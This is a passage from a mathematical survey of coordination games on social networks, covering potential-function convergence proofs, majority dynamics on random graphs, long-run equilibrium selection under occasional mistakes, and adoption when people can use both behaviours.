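Suppose person *i* uses B and *m* of their *d_i* neighbours use A. If *i* switches to A, the number of A–A links rises by *m* and the sum rises by *q_i d_i*, so *P* changes by *m* − *q_i d_i*. This is positive exactly when more than a share *q_i* of the neighbours use A, which is when A is the better choice. A switch from A to B changes *P* by *q_i d_i* − *m*, which is positive exactly when B is the better choice. Every improving switch therefore raises *P*, so no arrangement can occur twice. There are finitely many arrangements, so the switching ends, and it can end only at a Nash equilibrium. The proof requires tied people to keep their current behaviour, because a tied person who switches leaves *P* unchanged and could go back and forth for ever.

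In Neary's six-person network, described earlier, the threshold is 0.6, and persons 2, 4, 5 and 6 start with A. They have three A–A links, and their neighbour counts add up to eight, so *P* = 3 − 0.6 × 8 = −1.8. If persons 6, 2, 4 and 5 switch to B in that order, *P* rises to −1.6, −0.8, −0.6 and finally 0, with everyone using B. If persons 1 and 3 switch to A instead, *P* rises to −1.4 and then −1, with everyone using A. Play stops there, although 0 is higher, because any single switch would lower *P*. The potential guarantees that people settle, but possibly at a local peak.

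*P* also gives a bound on the number of switches. If ties cannot occur, replacing *q_i d_i* by the nearest number halfway between two whole numbers changes nobody's choices. For example, someone who needs three neighbours gets 2.5. Each switch then raises *P* by at least 1/2. With *L* links, *P* always lies between −*L* and *L*, so there are at most 4*L* switches. The number of turns can be larger, because people may take a turn without switching. For majority rule, *On the Non-Progressive Spread of Influence through Social Networks* (2011) gives a bound on the number of turns that is of the order of the number of links times the number of people.

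When everyone has the same *a* and *b*, the potential ranks outcomes in the same order as the total payoff from all links. Let *M* be the number of A–A links and *X* the number of links between a user of A and a user of B. Counting the neighbours of all users of A gives 2*M* + *X*, since each A–A link counts twice. With *q* = *b*/(*a* + *b*),

(*a* + *b*)*P* = (*a* + *b*)*M* − *b*(2*M* + *X*) = (*a* − *b*)*M* − *bX*.

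If we count each link's payoff once, the total is *aM* + *b*(*L* − *M* − *X*), which equals (*a* + *b*)*P* + *bL*. The two rankings agree because both people on a link earn the same from it, so when a person gains by switching, their neighbours together gain the same amount.

This agreement depends on the basic game. In the 4-and-3 game, where *q* is 3/4, *P* is 0 when everyone uses B and −*L*/2 when everyone uses A, although everyone is better off with A. For any common threshold, *P* is higher with everyone on A than with everyone on B exactly when *q* is below 1/2, which is when A is risk-dominant. The next section uses this to work out which behaviour prevails in the long run if people occasionally make mistakes. With personal payoffs, *P* still rises at every improving switch, but the total payoff may fall, because a neighbour who cares a great deal about matching on B may lose more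 than I gain by switching to A.

### Everyone at once

Suppose everyone revises at once, links run both ways and each person follows a threshold rule. In the early 1980s Goles and Olivos, and independently Poljak and Sůra, proved that any finite network then ends either in an equilibrium or in a cycle of length two, as in the alternating ring. Each person eventually keeps one behaviour or switches at every step. Haslegrave and Cannings (2018), in *Majority dynamics with one nonconformist*, remark that a fixed limit on cycle length is not obvious in advance.

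Adam and colleagues prove the theorem by turning simultaneous revision into revision by turns. They make a left and a right copy of each person, and link *i*'s left copy to *j*'s right copy whenever *i* and *j* are neighbours. The left copies start with the behaviours people use at step 0. The right copies respond to the left ones, which gives them the behaviours of step 1. The left copies then respond to the right ones, which gives them the behaviours of step 2, and so on.

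Left copies have no links to one another, so they can revise together or one at a time with the same result, and the same is true of right copies. The doubled network therefore behaves as if its members revised one at a time, so it must settle. Once it has, the left copies show what people do at every even step and the right copies what they do at every odd step. If the two patterns are the same, the original network is in equilibrium. Otherwise it alternates between them.

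Adam and colleagues count conflict links, which join people who behave differently, instead of using the potential *P* itself. They attach to each person extra people who never change, some using A and some using B, so that every threshold becomes a simple majority of an odd number of neighbours. Each switch then removes at least one conflict link. Haslegrave and Cannings add no extra people. They count the pairs of neighbours in which one uses A at one step and the other uses A at the next, then subtract the thresholds of everyone using A at either step. The result is the potential of the doubled network.

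Counting conflict links also gives an upper bound on how long people take to settle. A network of *n* people has at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, and the extra people and copies multiply this by at most a constant, so Adam and colleagues obtain a bound of *cn*² steps for some constant *c*. If nobody has more than a fixed number of neighbours, the bound grows only in proportion to *n*. On trees and on rings with an even number of people, the bound is *n* steps.

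They also conjectured that *n* steps are enough on any network whose people can be split into two groups with links only between the groups. By the doubling argument, 2*n* steps would then be enough on every network. The conjecture turned out to be false. *Convergence Properties of Dynamic Processes on Graphs* (2024) reports that Frischknecht and colleagues showed in 2013 that the *n*² bound is almost exact. But such slow cases are unusual, and *On the Non-Progressive Spread of Influence through Social Networks* found that majority rule settled quickly on several real-world networks.

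Cycles of length two can be very common. Adam and colleagues show that any two equilibria on a network with two sides combine into a cycle. One side starts in the first equilibrium and the other side in the second, and the sides swap equilibria at every step. The alternating ring combines the equilibrium where everyone uses A with the one where everyone uses B. The ring of 30 people from the section on finite networks has at least 1,024 equilibria, so it has at least 1,024 × 1,023/2 = 523,776 such cycles.

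But the cycles require everyone to keep revising at the same time. Suppose each person revises at a given step only with probability 1/2. From any arrangement, some sequence of switches by one person at a time leads to an equilibrium, and there is always some chance that this sequence happens next. So people eventually reach an equilibrium with probability 1. For example, two people who start with different behaviours have an even chance of matching at each step, because they match whenever exactly one of them revises.

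The network can settle with both behaviours in use because each person's neighbours are fixed. *Consensus times for monotone aggregation dynamics* (Mossel, 2026) studies a population of *N* people in which one person at a time revises after sampling a few people from the whole population. If that person follows the majority of three people sampled, for example, everyone ends up with the same behaviour, after an expected number of single revisions of at most order *N* log *N*. No cluster can keep a different behaviour permanently, because nobody has a lasting set of neighbours.

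### Where the theorem fails

The potential works because a link matters to both people on it. Behaviour can cycle forever if *n* people stand in a ring and each cares only about matching the person before them. If one person uses A, the rest use B and everyone updates at once, then the person after the A user switches to A and the original user switches to B. The single A travels around the ring, returning to its starting point after *n* steps. The same cycle can occur when people take turns, if the next person switches to A before the original user returns to B. Every move is then an improvement for the mover, who gains a match with the person before them. But the move may break a match for the person after them, whose payoff does not affect the mover's choice.

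Chistikov and colleagues prove that when influence is one-sided, predicting whether people will settle under simultaneous majority rule is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. In the proof, a pair of people who behave differently represents "true" or "false", depending on which of them uses A. Swapping the two turns true into false. A person who follows the majority of two others and someone fixed on B uses A only if both of the others do. A network of such parts can imitate any computation that uses a moderate amount of memory, and whether its people settle depends on how the computation ends. Nobody in the network needs to follow more than six people.

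If influence never runs in a circle, some people are influenced by nobody, and they never change. Those who follow only them settle next, and so on, so the number of steps is at most the length of the longest chain of influence. Chistikov and colleagues give an example of two groups that each settle from every start when separate, but can fail to settle once one person in the first group influences someone in the second.

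A single person who does not follow a threshold rule can also produce longer cycles. Haslegrave and Cannings let one person adopt A only when few enough of their neighbours use it, while everyone else follows thresholds and links still run both ways. The possible cycle lengths are 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10. If no two of that person's neighbours are neighbours of each other, only 1, 2 and 4 are possible, whatever rule the person follows. If the person can follow any rule and their neighbours can be linked to each other, a cycle can have any length.

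On infinite networks, some people may never settle at all. *Convergence, unanimity and disagreement in majority dynamics on unimodular graphs* (Benjamini, Chan and colleagues, 2014) arranges people in levels that roughly double in size and links everyone to their own level and the levels on either side. Most of a person's neighbours are in the next level out, so at every step each level adopts the behaviour of the one beyond it. If the starting behaviours are random, the innermost person receives an endless sequence of random behaviours from further and further out. The example needs people further out to have more and more neighbours. Haslegrave and Cannings credit Gadi Moran with a proof that cycles again have length at most two if the number of neighbours is bounded and the network grows slowly, in the sense of Morris's condition from the previous section.

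### Majority rule from a random start

The theorem shows that people stop changing or alternate, but not whether they end up agreeing. Much of the work on that question concerns random networks, in which each pair of *N* people is linked independently with probability *p*, so that each person has about *d* = *pN* neighbours on average. Each person tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B. Then, every day, everyone switches to whatever most of their neighbours used the day before, or keeps their behaviour if there is a tie.

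When payoffs are unequal, people usually settle on the better behaviour very quickly. Suppose *d* = 100 and *q* = 0.4. A typical person sees A in about half of their neighbours, give or take 5 percentage points, so only about 2 per cent of people fall below the threshold on the first day. On the second day, almost all of those people's neighbours have A. In *Best Response Dynamics on Random Graphs*, Chellig, Durbac and Fountoulakis (2020) prove that if *d* is more than a certain multiple of ln *N*, everyone has the better behaviour after a single round. They also find a sharp threshold at a lower density, above which the largest connected part of the network reaches agreement within a number of rounds of the order of ln *N*. At densities below that threshold, small groups inside the largest part hold out.

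Majority rule is harder because the random start favours neither behaviour by much. The number of people using A typically differs from *N*/2 by about half the square root of *N*, which is about 500 people in a population of a million. The question is whether such a small imbalance grows or disappears under majority rule.

Benjamini and colleagues conjectured that the outcome depends on whether *d* grows with the population. If *d* grows, however slowly, nearly everyone should end up with the same behaviour with probability approaching 1. If *d* stays bounded, the share using A should remain close to one half.

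We expect agreement because a small lead grows by a factor of roughly √*d* each day. Suppose *N*/2 + *Δ* people use A. Among a person's *d* neighbours, users of A then outnumber users of B by 2*Δd*/*N* on average, with random variation of about √*d*. The average difference is smaller than the random variation, and their ratio is 2*Δ*√*d*/*N*. By the normal distribution, the probability that a person sees a majority for A exceeds one half by about 0.4 times this ratio. Multiplying by the *N* people gives a new lead of about 0.8*Δ*√*d*.

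With a million people and *d* = 100, a lead of 500 gives the average person only 0.1 more neighbours using A than B, against random variation of 10. The probability of seeing a majority for A is then 50.4 per cent, which in a million people makes a lead of 4,000 after the first day. If later days work like the first, the lead is about 32,000 after the second day and 240,000 after the third. By then the average person sees 74 neighbours using A and 26 using B, and a day or two later everyone uses A. A starting lead of order √*N* must grow by a factor of order √*N* to reach the whole population, which takes about 1/*ε* days if *d* = *N*^*ε*.

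The proof becomes difficult after the first day. On the first day, the coin tosses are independent of the links. From then on, people's behaviour depends on who their neighbours are, so a person's neighbours are no longer a random sample of users of A and B. Most proofs followed the lead for a day or two, until it was large enough that this dependence no longer mattered. Kim and Tran (2025), in *A new density limit for unanimity in majority dynamics on random graphs*, explain that a lead of order *N*/√*d* is large enough. The network is so well mixed that, with a lead of this size, A wins regardless of which people use it, and the number of people using B shrinks by a factor of about *d* every day.

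This determines how sparse a network each method can handle. After *k* days of growth, the lead is of order √*N* · (√*d*)^*k*, and it reaches *N*/√*d* only if *d* is at least of order *N*^(1/(*k*+1)). Following the process for one day therefore requires *d* of order *N*^(1/2), and following it for two days requires *N*^(1/3). The results came in roughly this order:

- Benjamini and colleagues proved that for *d* of at least a large constant times *N*^(1/2), everyone adopts the initial majority's behaviour within four days with probability at least 0.4.
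- Fountoulakis, Kang and Makai (2019), in *Resolution of a conjecture on majority dynamics*, raised this probability as close to 1 as one likes in the same range.
- Chakraborti, Kim, Lee and Tran (2021), in *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs*, followed the second day as well and reached *N*^(2/5) log *N*, with agreement after six days.
- Kim and Tran reached *N*^(1/3), up to a logarithmic factor, and Jaffe (2025), in *A new bound in Majority Dynamics on Random Graphs*, removed that factor.

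Goel and Sah (2026), in *Majority Dynamics on Sparse Random Graphs*, proved the conjecture for *d* at least *N*^*ε*, for any fixed *ε* above zero. With probability approaching 1 as *N* grows, everyone has the same behaviour after a number of days of order 1/*ε*, which does not depend on *N*. When *d* is of order *N*^*ε* with *ε* below 1/2, this takes at most 2⌊1/*ε*⌋ + 2 days, where ⌊1/*ε*⌋ is 1/*ε* rounded down. That is at most 8 days when *ε* = 1/3 and 22 when *ε* = 1/10.

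Goel and Sah handle the dependence between behaviour and links by grouping people according to everything they have done so far. After *k* days there are 2^*k* possible histories. Knowing how many neighbours each person has in each group is enough to determine what people do next, so the rest of the network can stay random. They show that the groups' sizes and the numbers of links between them follow a predictable path, and that the leading behaviour gains within every group, so the gains add up. This step can be repeated for any fixed number of days. The paper comes with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Goel and Sah wrote the original argument themselves, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra translated it into Lean in five days under their direction.

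A smaller lead can be enough if the network is dense. Kim and Tran recall a result of Linh Tran and Van Vu for networks in which half of all pairs are linked. If *N*/2 + 6 people start with A, everyone ends with A with probability at least 99 per cent, however large the population. In sparser networks, the lead grows to order *Δ*√(*pN*) on the first day, while chance variation is of order √*N*. The lead must at least outweigh this variation, so *Δ* must be at least of order 1/√*p*. Tran and Vu conjectured that this is also enough, and the conjecture is open for sparse networks.

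The random network has no communities, which makes agreement easier. Dumitriu, Juo and Wang (2026), in *Majority Dynamics on Assortative Sparse Stochastic Block Models*, study two communities with more links inside each than between them, and redraw the links at each update. The larger side takes between three updates and a number that grows like a power of *N* to convert everyone, depending on its initial advantage. On a fixed network, such communities can be clusters, which may never switch.

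The conjecture remains open for networks in which *d* grows more slowly than every power of *N*, for example like ln *N* or (ln *N*)¹⁰. If *d* is much below ln *N*, some people have no neighbours and never switch, so the population can at best nearly agree. For bounded *d*, Benjamini and colleagues proved that on a random network in which everyone has exactly four neighbours, the population almost certainly never agrees, even if only a third of the people start with one of the two behaviours. One obstacle is a closed loop of people who all start with the same behaviour. Each has at least two of four neighbours on their side, and tied people do not switch, so the loop never changes.

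## Proofs about occasional mistakes: which behaviour wins in the long run, and how fast

The proofs so far assume that people always choose a best response to their neighbours when they revise. If everyone uses B, everyone then keeps using it forever, however good A is. This section allows occasional mistakes, meaning any choices that are not best responses, whether they come from an error, an experiment or a passing personal reason. Enough mistakes can turn any pattern of A and B into any other, so no equilibrium is permanent and the starting point eventually stops mattering. We can then ask what share of the time people spend in each pattern and how long they take to leave a bad one.

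### Two kinds of mistake

The simpler assumption is that a person who revises chooses the worse behaviour with a small fixed probability *ε*, however much payoff they lose by doing so.

Under the logit rule, costly mistakes are rarer. If *m* of a person's *d* neighbours use A, then A would earn *am* and B would earn *b*(*d* − *m*). The person chooses A with probability

exp(*βam*) / [exp(*βam*) + exp(*βb*(*d* − *m*))],

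where exp(*x*) means e to the power *x*. The number *β* measures how strongly payoffs govern the choice. At *β* = 0 the person tosses a coin, and as *β* grows the rule approaches best response. Take *a* = 3, *b* = 2 and *β* = 1/2. A person whose four neighbours all use B would lose 8 by choosing A, and does so 1.8 per cent of the time. If two of the four use A, choosing B costs only 2, and the person makes that mistake 27 per cent of the time.

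### Long-run shares under the logit rule

Suppose people revise one at a time, in random order, by the logit rule. Let *W* be the total payoff over all links, counting each link once, so that an A–A link adds *a*, a B–B link adds *b* and a mismatched link adds nothing. In the long run, the probability of any particular pattern of behaviour is proportional to exp(*βW*).

To see why, compare two patterns that differ only in what person *i* does. Only *i*'s own links differ between them, so the difference in *W* equals the difference in *i*'s payoff. By the logit formula, the odds that *i* picks the first pattern over the second are therefore the ratio of their values of exp(*βW*). If patterns occur in proportion to exp(*βW*), switches from the first to the second happen as often as switches back. This is true of every such pair, so the proportions stay the same. No other proportions can last,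 because people can reach every pattern from every other.

Two people joined by one link have four possible patterns. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, *W* is 3 if both use A, 2 if both use B, and 0 in the two patterns where they differ. At *β* = 1, both use A 68 per cent of the time, both use B 25 per cent of the time, and they differ 7 per cent of the time. At *β* = 3, both use A 95 per cent of the time.

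In a network with *L* links, everyone using A is exp(*β*(*a* − *b*)*L*) times as likely as everyone using B. When *β* is small, the network still spends most of its time in mixed patterns because there are so many of them. As *β* grows, the probability concentrates on the pattern with the highest *W*, in which everyone uses the better behaviour.

When mismatches also give payoffs, the potential replaces *W*, and the risk-dominant behaviour wins in the long run as mistakes become rare. In the 4-and-3 game, people then spend nearly all their time on B. The argument requires each link to matter equally to both people, so it gives no such formula when influence is one-sided.

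In *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (1993), Lawrence Blume introduced the logit rule to games between neighbours. In a sequel, *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (1993), he points out that a population following this rule never settles permanently. However rare mistakes are, it keeps returning to the losing behaviour, though for a smaller share of the time as mistakes become rarer.

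The sequel also shows that a random order of revision can have some of the same effects as mistakes. Suppose one person on the four-neighbour grid uses A, everyone else uses B, and *q* is below 1/4. The outcome depends on who revises first among that person and the four neighbours. If a neighbour revises first, they switch to A, the two keep each other on A, and everyone eventually follows. A single adopter therefore converts everyone with probability 4/5.

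### Counting mistakes under a fixed error rate

With a fixed error rate, switches in the two directions usually don't balance, so the formula no longer holds. But when mistakes are very rare, we only need to count how many it takes to leave each equilibrium. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) does this for a population in which everyone plays everyone else.

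Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, give an example in which two people who both use A earn 8 each, and two who both use B earn 6 each. If they differ, the one using A earns 0 and the one using B earns 4. The threshold is 0.6, so B is risk-dominant, although everyone earns more when all use A. Suppose 100 people all respond at once to what the other 99 did in the previous step. If everyone uses A, 40 mistakes in the same step are enough for B to take over. If everyone uses B, it takes 61 mistakes for A to take over. These events have probabilities of order *ε*^40 and *ε*^61, so the population is roughly 1/*ε*^21 times as likely to leave A as to leave B. As *ε* shrinks, the share of time it spends on B approaches 1.

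Young's *The Evolution of Conventions*, also published in 1993, counts mistakes in the same way for games with any number of equilibria. It compares the smallest number of mistakes needed to move from each equilibrium to each of the others.

### Whether the choice of mistakes decides the winner

Bergin and Lipman used their example to challenge these results. Someone who earns 8, the highest payoff in the game, has little reason to experiment, while someone earning 6 might try A in the hope of something better. Suppose the error rate is *ε* when most people use B but *ε*^1.6 when most use A. Leaving A still takes 40 mistakes, but their joint probability is now of order *ε*^64. For small *ε*, this is less likely than leaving B, which has a probability of order *ε*^61, so the population spends nearly all its time on A.

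Bergin and Lipman prove that this holds in general. If the error rate can depend on the current pattern in any way, small error rates can produce any long-run outcome that was possible without mistakes, including any division of time between the equilibria. Rare mistakes therefore select an equilibrium only under an assumption about how error rates compare across patterns. Bergin and Lipman conclude that economists need a theory of why people make mistakes.

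One reply is that the reversal needs error rates that shrink at different speeds. Bergin and Lipman themselves show that if the rates are fixed multiples of one another, the original prediction survives as *ε* approaches zero. But *ε* may have to be very small before that prediction holds. If people on A err a hundredth as often as people on B, the 100 people in the example favour B only once *ε* is below about 1 in 6,500. At an error rate of 1 per cent they favour A.

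A better reply is to specify what the chance of a mistake depends on. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, cite a 2003 result of Blume's that the risk-dominant behaviour still prevails under a large class of rules, including the logit rule, in which a mistake becomes less likely as the payoff lost by making one rises. In the example, a mistake loses 4 per neighbour when everyone uses A and 6 when everyone uses B, so these rules make mistakes rarer when everyone uses B, which strengthens the original prediction.

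So the dispute is about whether people err less when a mistake would reduce their payoff more or when they are already doing well. In an experiment by Mäs and Nax, people erred less often when the loss was larger, which supports the first answer. Experience may matter too. Bergin and Lipman cite another result of Blume's, that many long-run outcomes are possible again if people quickly stop experimenting in situations they have often been in.

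### Equal payoffs and the physics of magnets

If *a* = *b*, neither behaviour is risk-dominant and neither is favoured in the long run. Mistakes then determine whether most people agree at any given time.

With equal payoffs, the logit rule gives the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets. Each atom points up or down, neighbouring atoms tend to align, and the probability of a pattern is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). Matching links lower the energy, and *β* corresponds to inverse temperature. If *a* is larger than *b*, the difference acts like a magnetic field that pulls everyone towards A.

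On a large four-neighbour grid, the Ising model has a sharp transition. Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 puts it where exp(*βa*) = 1 + √2, or *βa* ≈ 0.88. Above this value one behaviour keeps a majority across the whole grid, and below it each has about half. At the transition, a person whose four neighbours all agree goes against them 2.9 per cent of the time, and a person whose neighbours split three to one goes against the majority 14.6 per cent of the time. A long ring has no such transition, because a border between a block of A and a block of B lowers the total payoff by the same amount however long the blocks are, so borders appear all along the ring at any finite *β*.

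A fixed error rate with equal payoffs gives the majority-vote model. Yu (2016), in *Phase transition in the majority-vote model on the Archimedean lattices*, simulated this model on eleven regular grids, with tied people choosing at random. Yu found the critical error rate, above which neither behaviour keeps a common majority, by looking for the point where a statistic of the majority's size no longer depended on the size of the grid. On the four-neighbour grid this rate is 0.07518 ± 0.00003, so one behaviour keeps a common majority if people go against most of their neighbours less than about 7.5 per cent of the time.

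The critical rate is about 10.9 per cent on the triangular grid, where everyone has six neighbours, and 6.4 per cent on the honeycomb, where everyone has three. It is only 0.4 per cent on another grid, made of triangles and twelve-sided figures, where everyone also has three neighbours, so the number of neighbours alone does not determine the rate. Among grids with the same number of neighbours, Yu found higher critical rates where people had more neighbours of neighbours.

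The majority-vote model has no energy and no counterpart of exp(*βW*). Even so, the majority fades near the critical rate with the same exponents as in the Ising model. Some earlier simulations found different exponents and much higher critical rates on several grids. Yu could not reproduce their results with the same method and suspects a programming error.

### A crowd and a ring

When one behaviour is better, the remaining question is how long people take to reach it. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, argued that a long-run prediction matters only if people reach the predicted behaviour in a reasonable time. He compared two extreme networks.

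Suppose 100 people play with *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, so that *q* = 2/5 and A prevails in the long run. They all start with B and revise at the same time, with an error rate of 5 per cent. If everyone is linked to everyone else, A takes over only when at least 40 people err in the same step. On average, five people err per step, and the chance of 40 or more is about 6 in 10^26. At one step per second, the expected wait is tens of millions of times the age of the universe.

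If the same people are arranged on a ring with two neighbours each, two adjacent people who err in the same step are enough to start a switch to A. As on Morris's endless line, A then spreads from them in both directions, unless further mistakes interfere. Such a pair appears somewhere on the ring in about one step in five. The wait is shorter on a larger ring but longer in a larger fully mixed population, because 40 per cent of that population must err together. Ellison concluded that history largely decides what a large, fully mixed population does, while mistakes may decide the outcome when people have few neighbours.

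### Which networks change quickly

Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, show that the number of neighbours does not explain the difference between these cases. They use the logit rule and let mistakes become rare. To get from B to A, people must pass through patterns with a lower potential. Each order in which they could switch has a deepest drop in potential, and *D* is the smallest of these drops, measured from the worst starting pattern. The waiting time is roughly exp(*β*(*a* + *b*)*D*).

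We can work out this drop for *q* = 2/5, starting from everyone on B:

- On a ring, a block of *k* users of A has *k* − 1 links inside it, and its members have 2*k* neighbours in all. The potential is therefore *k* − 1 − 0.8*k*, or 0.2*k* − 1. It falls to −0.8 with the first person and then rises with each further one.
- On the four-neighbour grid, the potential is lowest, at −3.2, when seven people in a compact group use A. Beyond that size, a compact group gains more than it loses by growing. The drop is the same for a grid of a thousand people or a million.
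- On a random network where everyone has three neighbours, there are few short loops, so *s* connected people have about *s* − 1 links among them. The potential is then about −1 − 0.2*s*, and falls with every new adopter until a sizeable share of the population uses A. The drop therefore grows in proportion to the population, and the waiting time grows exponentially.

Montanari and Saberi prove the general versions. The waiting time has an upper bound that does not depend on the population if people occupy positions in space, without too much crowding, and are linked only to others within a fixed distance. On random networks where everyone has *k* neighbours, the waiting time grows exponentially with the population for any *q* above 1/*k*. When *q* is below 1/*k*, a single neighbour using A is enough to make A the better choice.

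On grids where everyone also has a few links to people further away, the waiting time again grows exponentially if the chance of a link falls slowly enough with distance. If it falls faster, A spreads across most of the grid, but small, densely connected groups delay its spread to the rest.

Diseases, by contrast, spread fastest on well-connected networks, and people with many links speed them up, as Montanari and Saberi (2009) note in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*. One contact can pass on a disease, so a link to a distant place can start a new outbreak there. In the coordination game, one distant contact usually leaves a person below the threshold, and the link mainly adds another neighbour who uses B.

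Small groups can help A spread even where best responses alone could not. In Morris's network of families, each person knows the three others in the family and one outsider, and the contagion threshold is 1/4. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, *q* is 1/3, so no finite group can convert everyone by best responses. But if a whole family uses A, the potential is 6 − 16/3, or about 0.67, higher than when it uses B. On the way there, the potential falls by at most 1.67. Each family can therefore switch by itself, after a wait that does not depend on the number of families. Young made such clusters central to *The Dynamics of Social Innovation* (2011). The general condition, from his earlier work, is that everyone belongs to such a small group, and the upper limit on the waiting time then depends on the size of the groups.

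Simulations by Xia and colleagues in 2025 seem to conflict with this, because coordination games took longer to reach equilibrium on more clustered networks. However, the study measured time by the number of switches before people settled, and clustered networks needed more switches because the favoured behaviour spread to more people.

### Limits that hold on every network

Montanari and Saberi's results describe what happens as mistakes become very rare. If mistakes are fairly common and A is much better, the shape of the network matters far less. Young showed in 2011 that A spreads fast on every network where nobody has more than *D* neighbours if *a* is more than *D* − 1 times *b*. If *D* is 20, *a* has to be more than 19 times *b*. Kreindler and Young prove that a much weaker condition is enough, and that condition does not depend on the number of neighbours.

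This model uses the logit rule but divides payoffs by the number of neighbours, so the chance of a mistake depends only on the share of neighbours using A. The probability of choosing A when a share *x* of neighbours use it is *f*(*x*), and *f*(0) is the initial error rate. In each revision period, each person revises once on average. If the initial error rate is at least 5 per cent and *a* is at least 2.5 times *b*, a gain of 150 per cent, A reaches half the population, weighted by number of neighbours, in under 80 periods on average.

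The proof uses a straight line drawn below the curve *f*. With this way of counting people, the average share of neighbours using A equals the share of the population using A. On a straight line, the average of the values is the value at the average, so the line gives a lower limit on adoption regardless of who is linked to whom. For a 5 per cent error rate and a 150 per cent gain, the best line has a height of about 0.514 at *x* = 1/2. Below one half, the share using A therefore rises by at least 0.014 per period on average, and it takes at most about 70 periods to reach one half.

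Kreindler and Young also consider a communication technology that is twice as good as the old one. If people reconsider once a week, and one in ten would adopt the new one with no neighbour using it, it becomes widespread within seven months on any network. These are high rates of experimentation, since even at 5 per cent a person with no neighbours using A would try it about once in 20 periods.

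Counting people by their links can also make the result look stronger than it is. In a star, one central person is linked to everyone else and the others have no other links, so the centre alone makes up half the total. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019), in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, prove a limit for the share of people when each person counts equally. Their proof also covers one-sided influence, networks that change over time and many other kinds of mistake.

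These proofs also replace the curve with a line below it, then treat the line as describing a different process. In that process, with the numbers above, a person who revises tosses a coin 3 per cent of the time and otherwise copies a random neighbour. The coin comes up A with probability 0.98. Each person's behaviour therefore traces back, through a chain of copying, to either a coin toss or the original B. The expected share of people whose behaviour traces back to a toss grows at the same rate on every network and passes one half after about 23 periods.

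On some networks, though, most people's behaviour may depend on the same few tosses, which could all come up B. Arieli and colleagues use an inequality from probability theory to show that the probability of an outcome at least as good as the average is at least 0.14 times the coin's probability of coming up A. Allowing for repeated attempts, half the people therefore use A after at most about 420 periods on average. Arieli and colleagues also show that about 24 periods are enough on large networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

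The method fails if A is only slightly better or mistakes are too rare, because the line then starts below zero. On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the wait for A to spread can then grow exponentially with that number. On a star, A still spreads quickly, because everyone except the centre responds only to the centre.

Quick adoption of A on a star does not last, however. The centre eventually switches back to B and the others follow. The average time until fewer than half use A has an upper limit that does not depend on the population size. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, the expected time until a substantial fall in adoption grows exponentially with the population size.

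## Proofs about people who can use both behaviours

So far everyone has had to choose between A and B. In practice people often use both. For example, they speak two languages, or keep accounts on two messaging services because their friends are divided between them. Allowing people to use both can help A, the better behaviour, to spread, since they can try it without giving up B. But it can also stop A from spreading, depending on the network and on how much is deducted from a person's payoff for using both.

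### Payoffs with a third option

Two linked people who have a behaviour in common use it with each other. If they have both in common, they use the better one. Using both behaviours lowers a person's total payoff by *c*, however many neighbours they have. We assume A is the better behaviour, so *a* is larger than *b*.

Suppose *m*_A of a person's neighbours use only A, *m*_B use only B, and *m*_AB use both. The person's choices then earn

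- *a*(*m*_A + *m*_AB) from A alone,
- *b*(*m*_B + *m*_AB) from B alone, and
- *a*(*m*_A + *m*_AB) + *b m*_B − *c* from both.

Someone who has A should therefore keep B as well if *b m*_B is more than *c*. Someone who has B should add A if *a m*_A + (*a* − *b*)*m*_AB is more than *c*. A neighbour who uses both counts for only *a* − *b* because adding A raises the payoff with that neighbour from *b* to *a*.

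A single threshold on the share of neighbours using A cannot describe these choices. Let *a* = 1.5, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.75, and consider a person with two neighbours. If one neighbour uses only A and the other only B, the person's best response is to use both, which earns 1.75, against 1.5 from A alone and 1 from B alone. If one neighbour uses both and the other only B, the best response is B alone, which earns 2, against 1.75 from both and 1.5 from A alone. The best response differs even though half the neighbours can use A in each case. It also depends on the number of neighbours, because the cost of using both is the same however many there are.

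If the initial adopters keep A and everyone else starts with B, people may still go from B to both, from both to A, or straight from B to A. They never move back, because each such move by a neighbour makes A more useful and B less so. This one-way movement depends on the starting point. In *Unstable diffusion in social networks* (2021), people can take up either or both of two activities and switch back, and one activity may spread widely for a time before the other replaces it.

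### Three costs on a line

When people on the endless line must choose between A and B, A always spreads if it is the better behaviour. The table gives the payoffs when people can also use both, for three costs of doing so, with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1.

| The two neighbours use | A alone | B alone | Both, *c* = 0.25 | Both, *c* = 0.75 | Both, *c* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
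| both and B | 1.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| A and both | 3 | 1 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 1.75 |

When *c* = 0.25, the person next to the adopters takes up both behaviours. The next person along then has one neighbour using both and one using only B, and also takes up both. The first person now has no neighbour who uses only B, so they drop B and save the cost of using both. A front of people using both moves along the line, people using only A follow two steps behind, and B disappears.

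When *c* = 0.75, the person next to the adopters again takes up both behaviours, but the next person keeps B. They can already use B with both neighbours, and adding A would improve one link by only 0.5, which is less than *c*. One person on each side of the adopters therefore uses both behaviours for ever, and everyone beyond them uses B.

When *c* = 1.25, using both is not worthwhile. The person next to the adopters has to choose one behaviour and takes A, which is better. The next person then faces the same choice, and A spreads directly.

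To find every cost at which the spread stops, keep *b* = 1 and let *a* lie between 1 and 2. The person next to the adopters prefers both to A alone if *a* + 1 − *c* > *a*, which means *c* < 1. The next person prefers B to both if 2 > *a* + 1 − *c*, which means *c* > *a* − 1, and prefers B to A because *a* is below 2. So A stops when

*a* − 1 < *c* < 1.

At *a* = 1.5 this range runs from 0.5 to 1, and at *a* = 1.1 from 0.1 to 1. If *a* is 2 or more, A spreads whatever the cost is. Easley and Kleinberg call the people who use both behaviours a bilingual "buffer zone". Users of B behind the buffer have little reason to learn A, because the people in the buffer can still deal with them.

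### Compatibility on general networks

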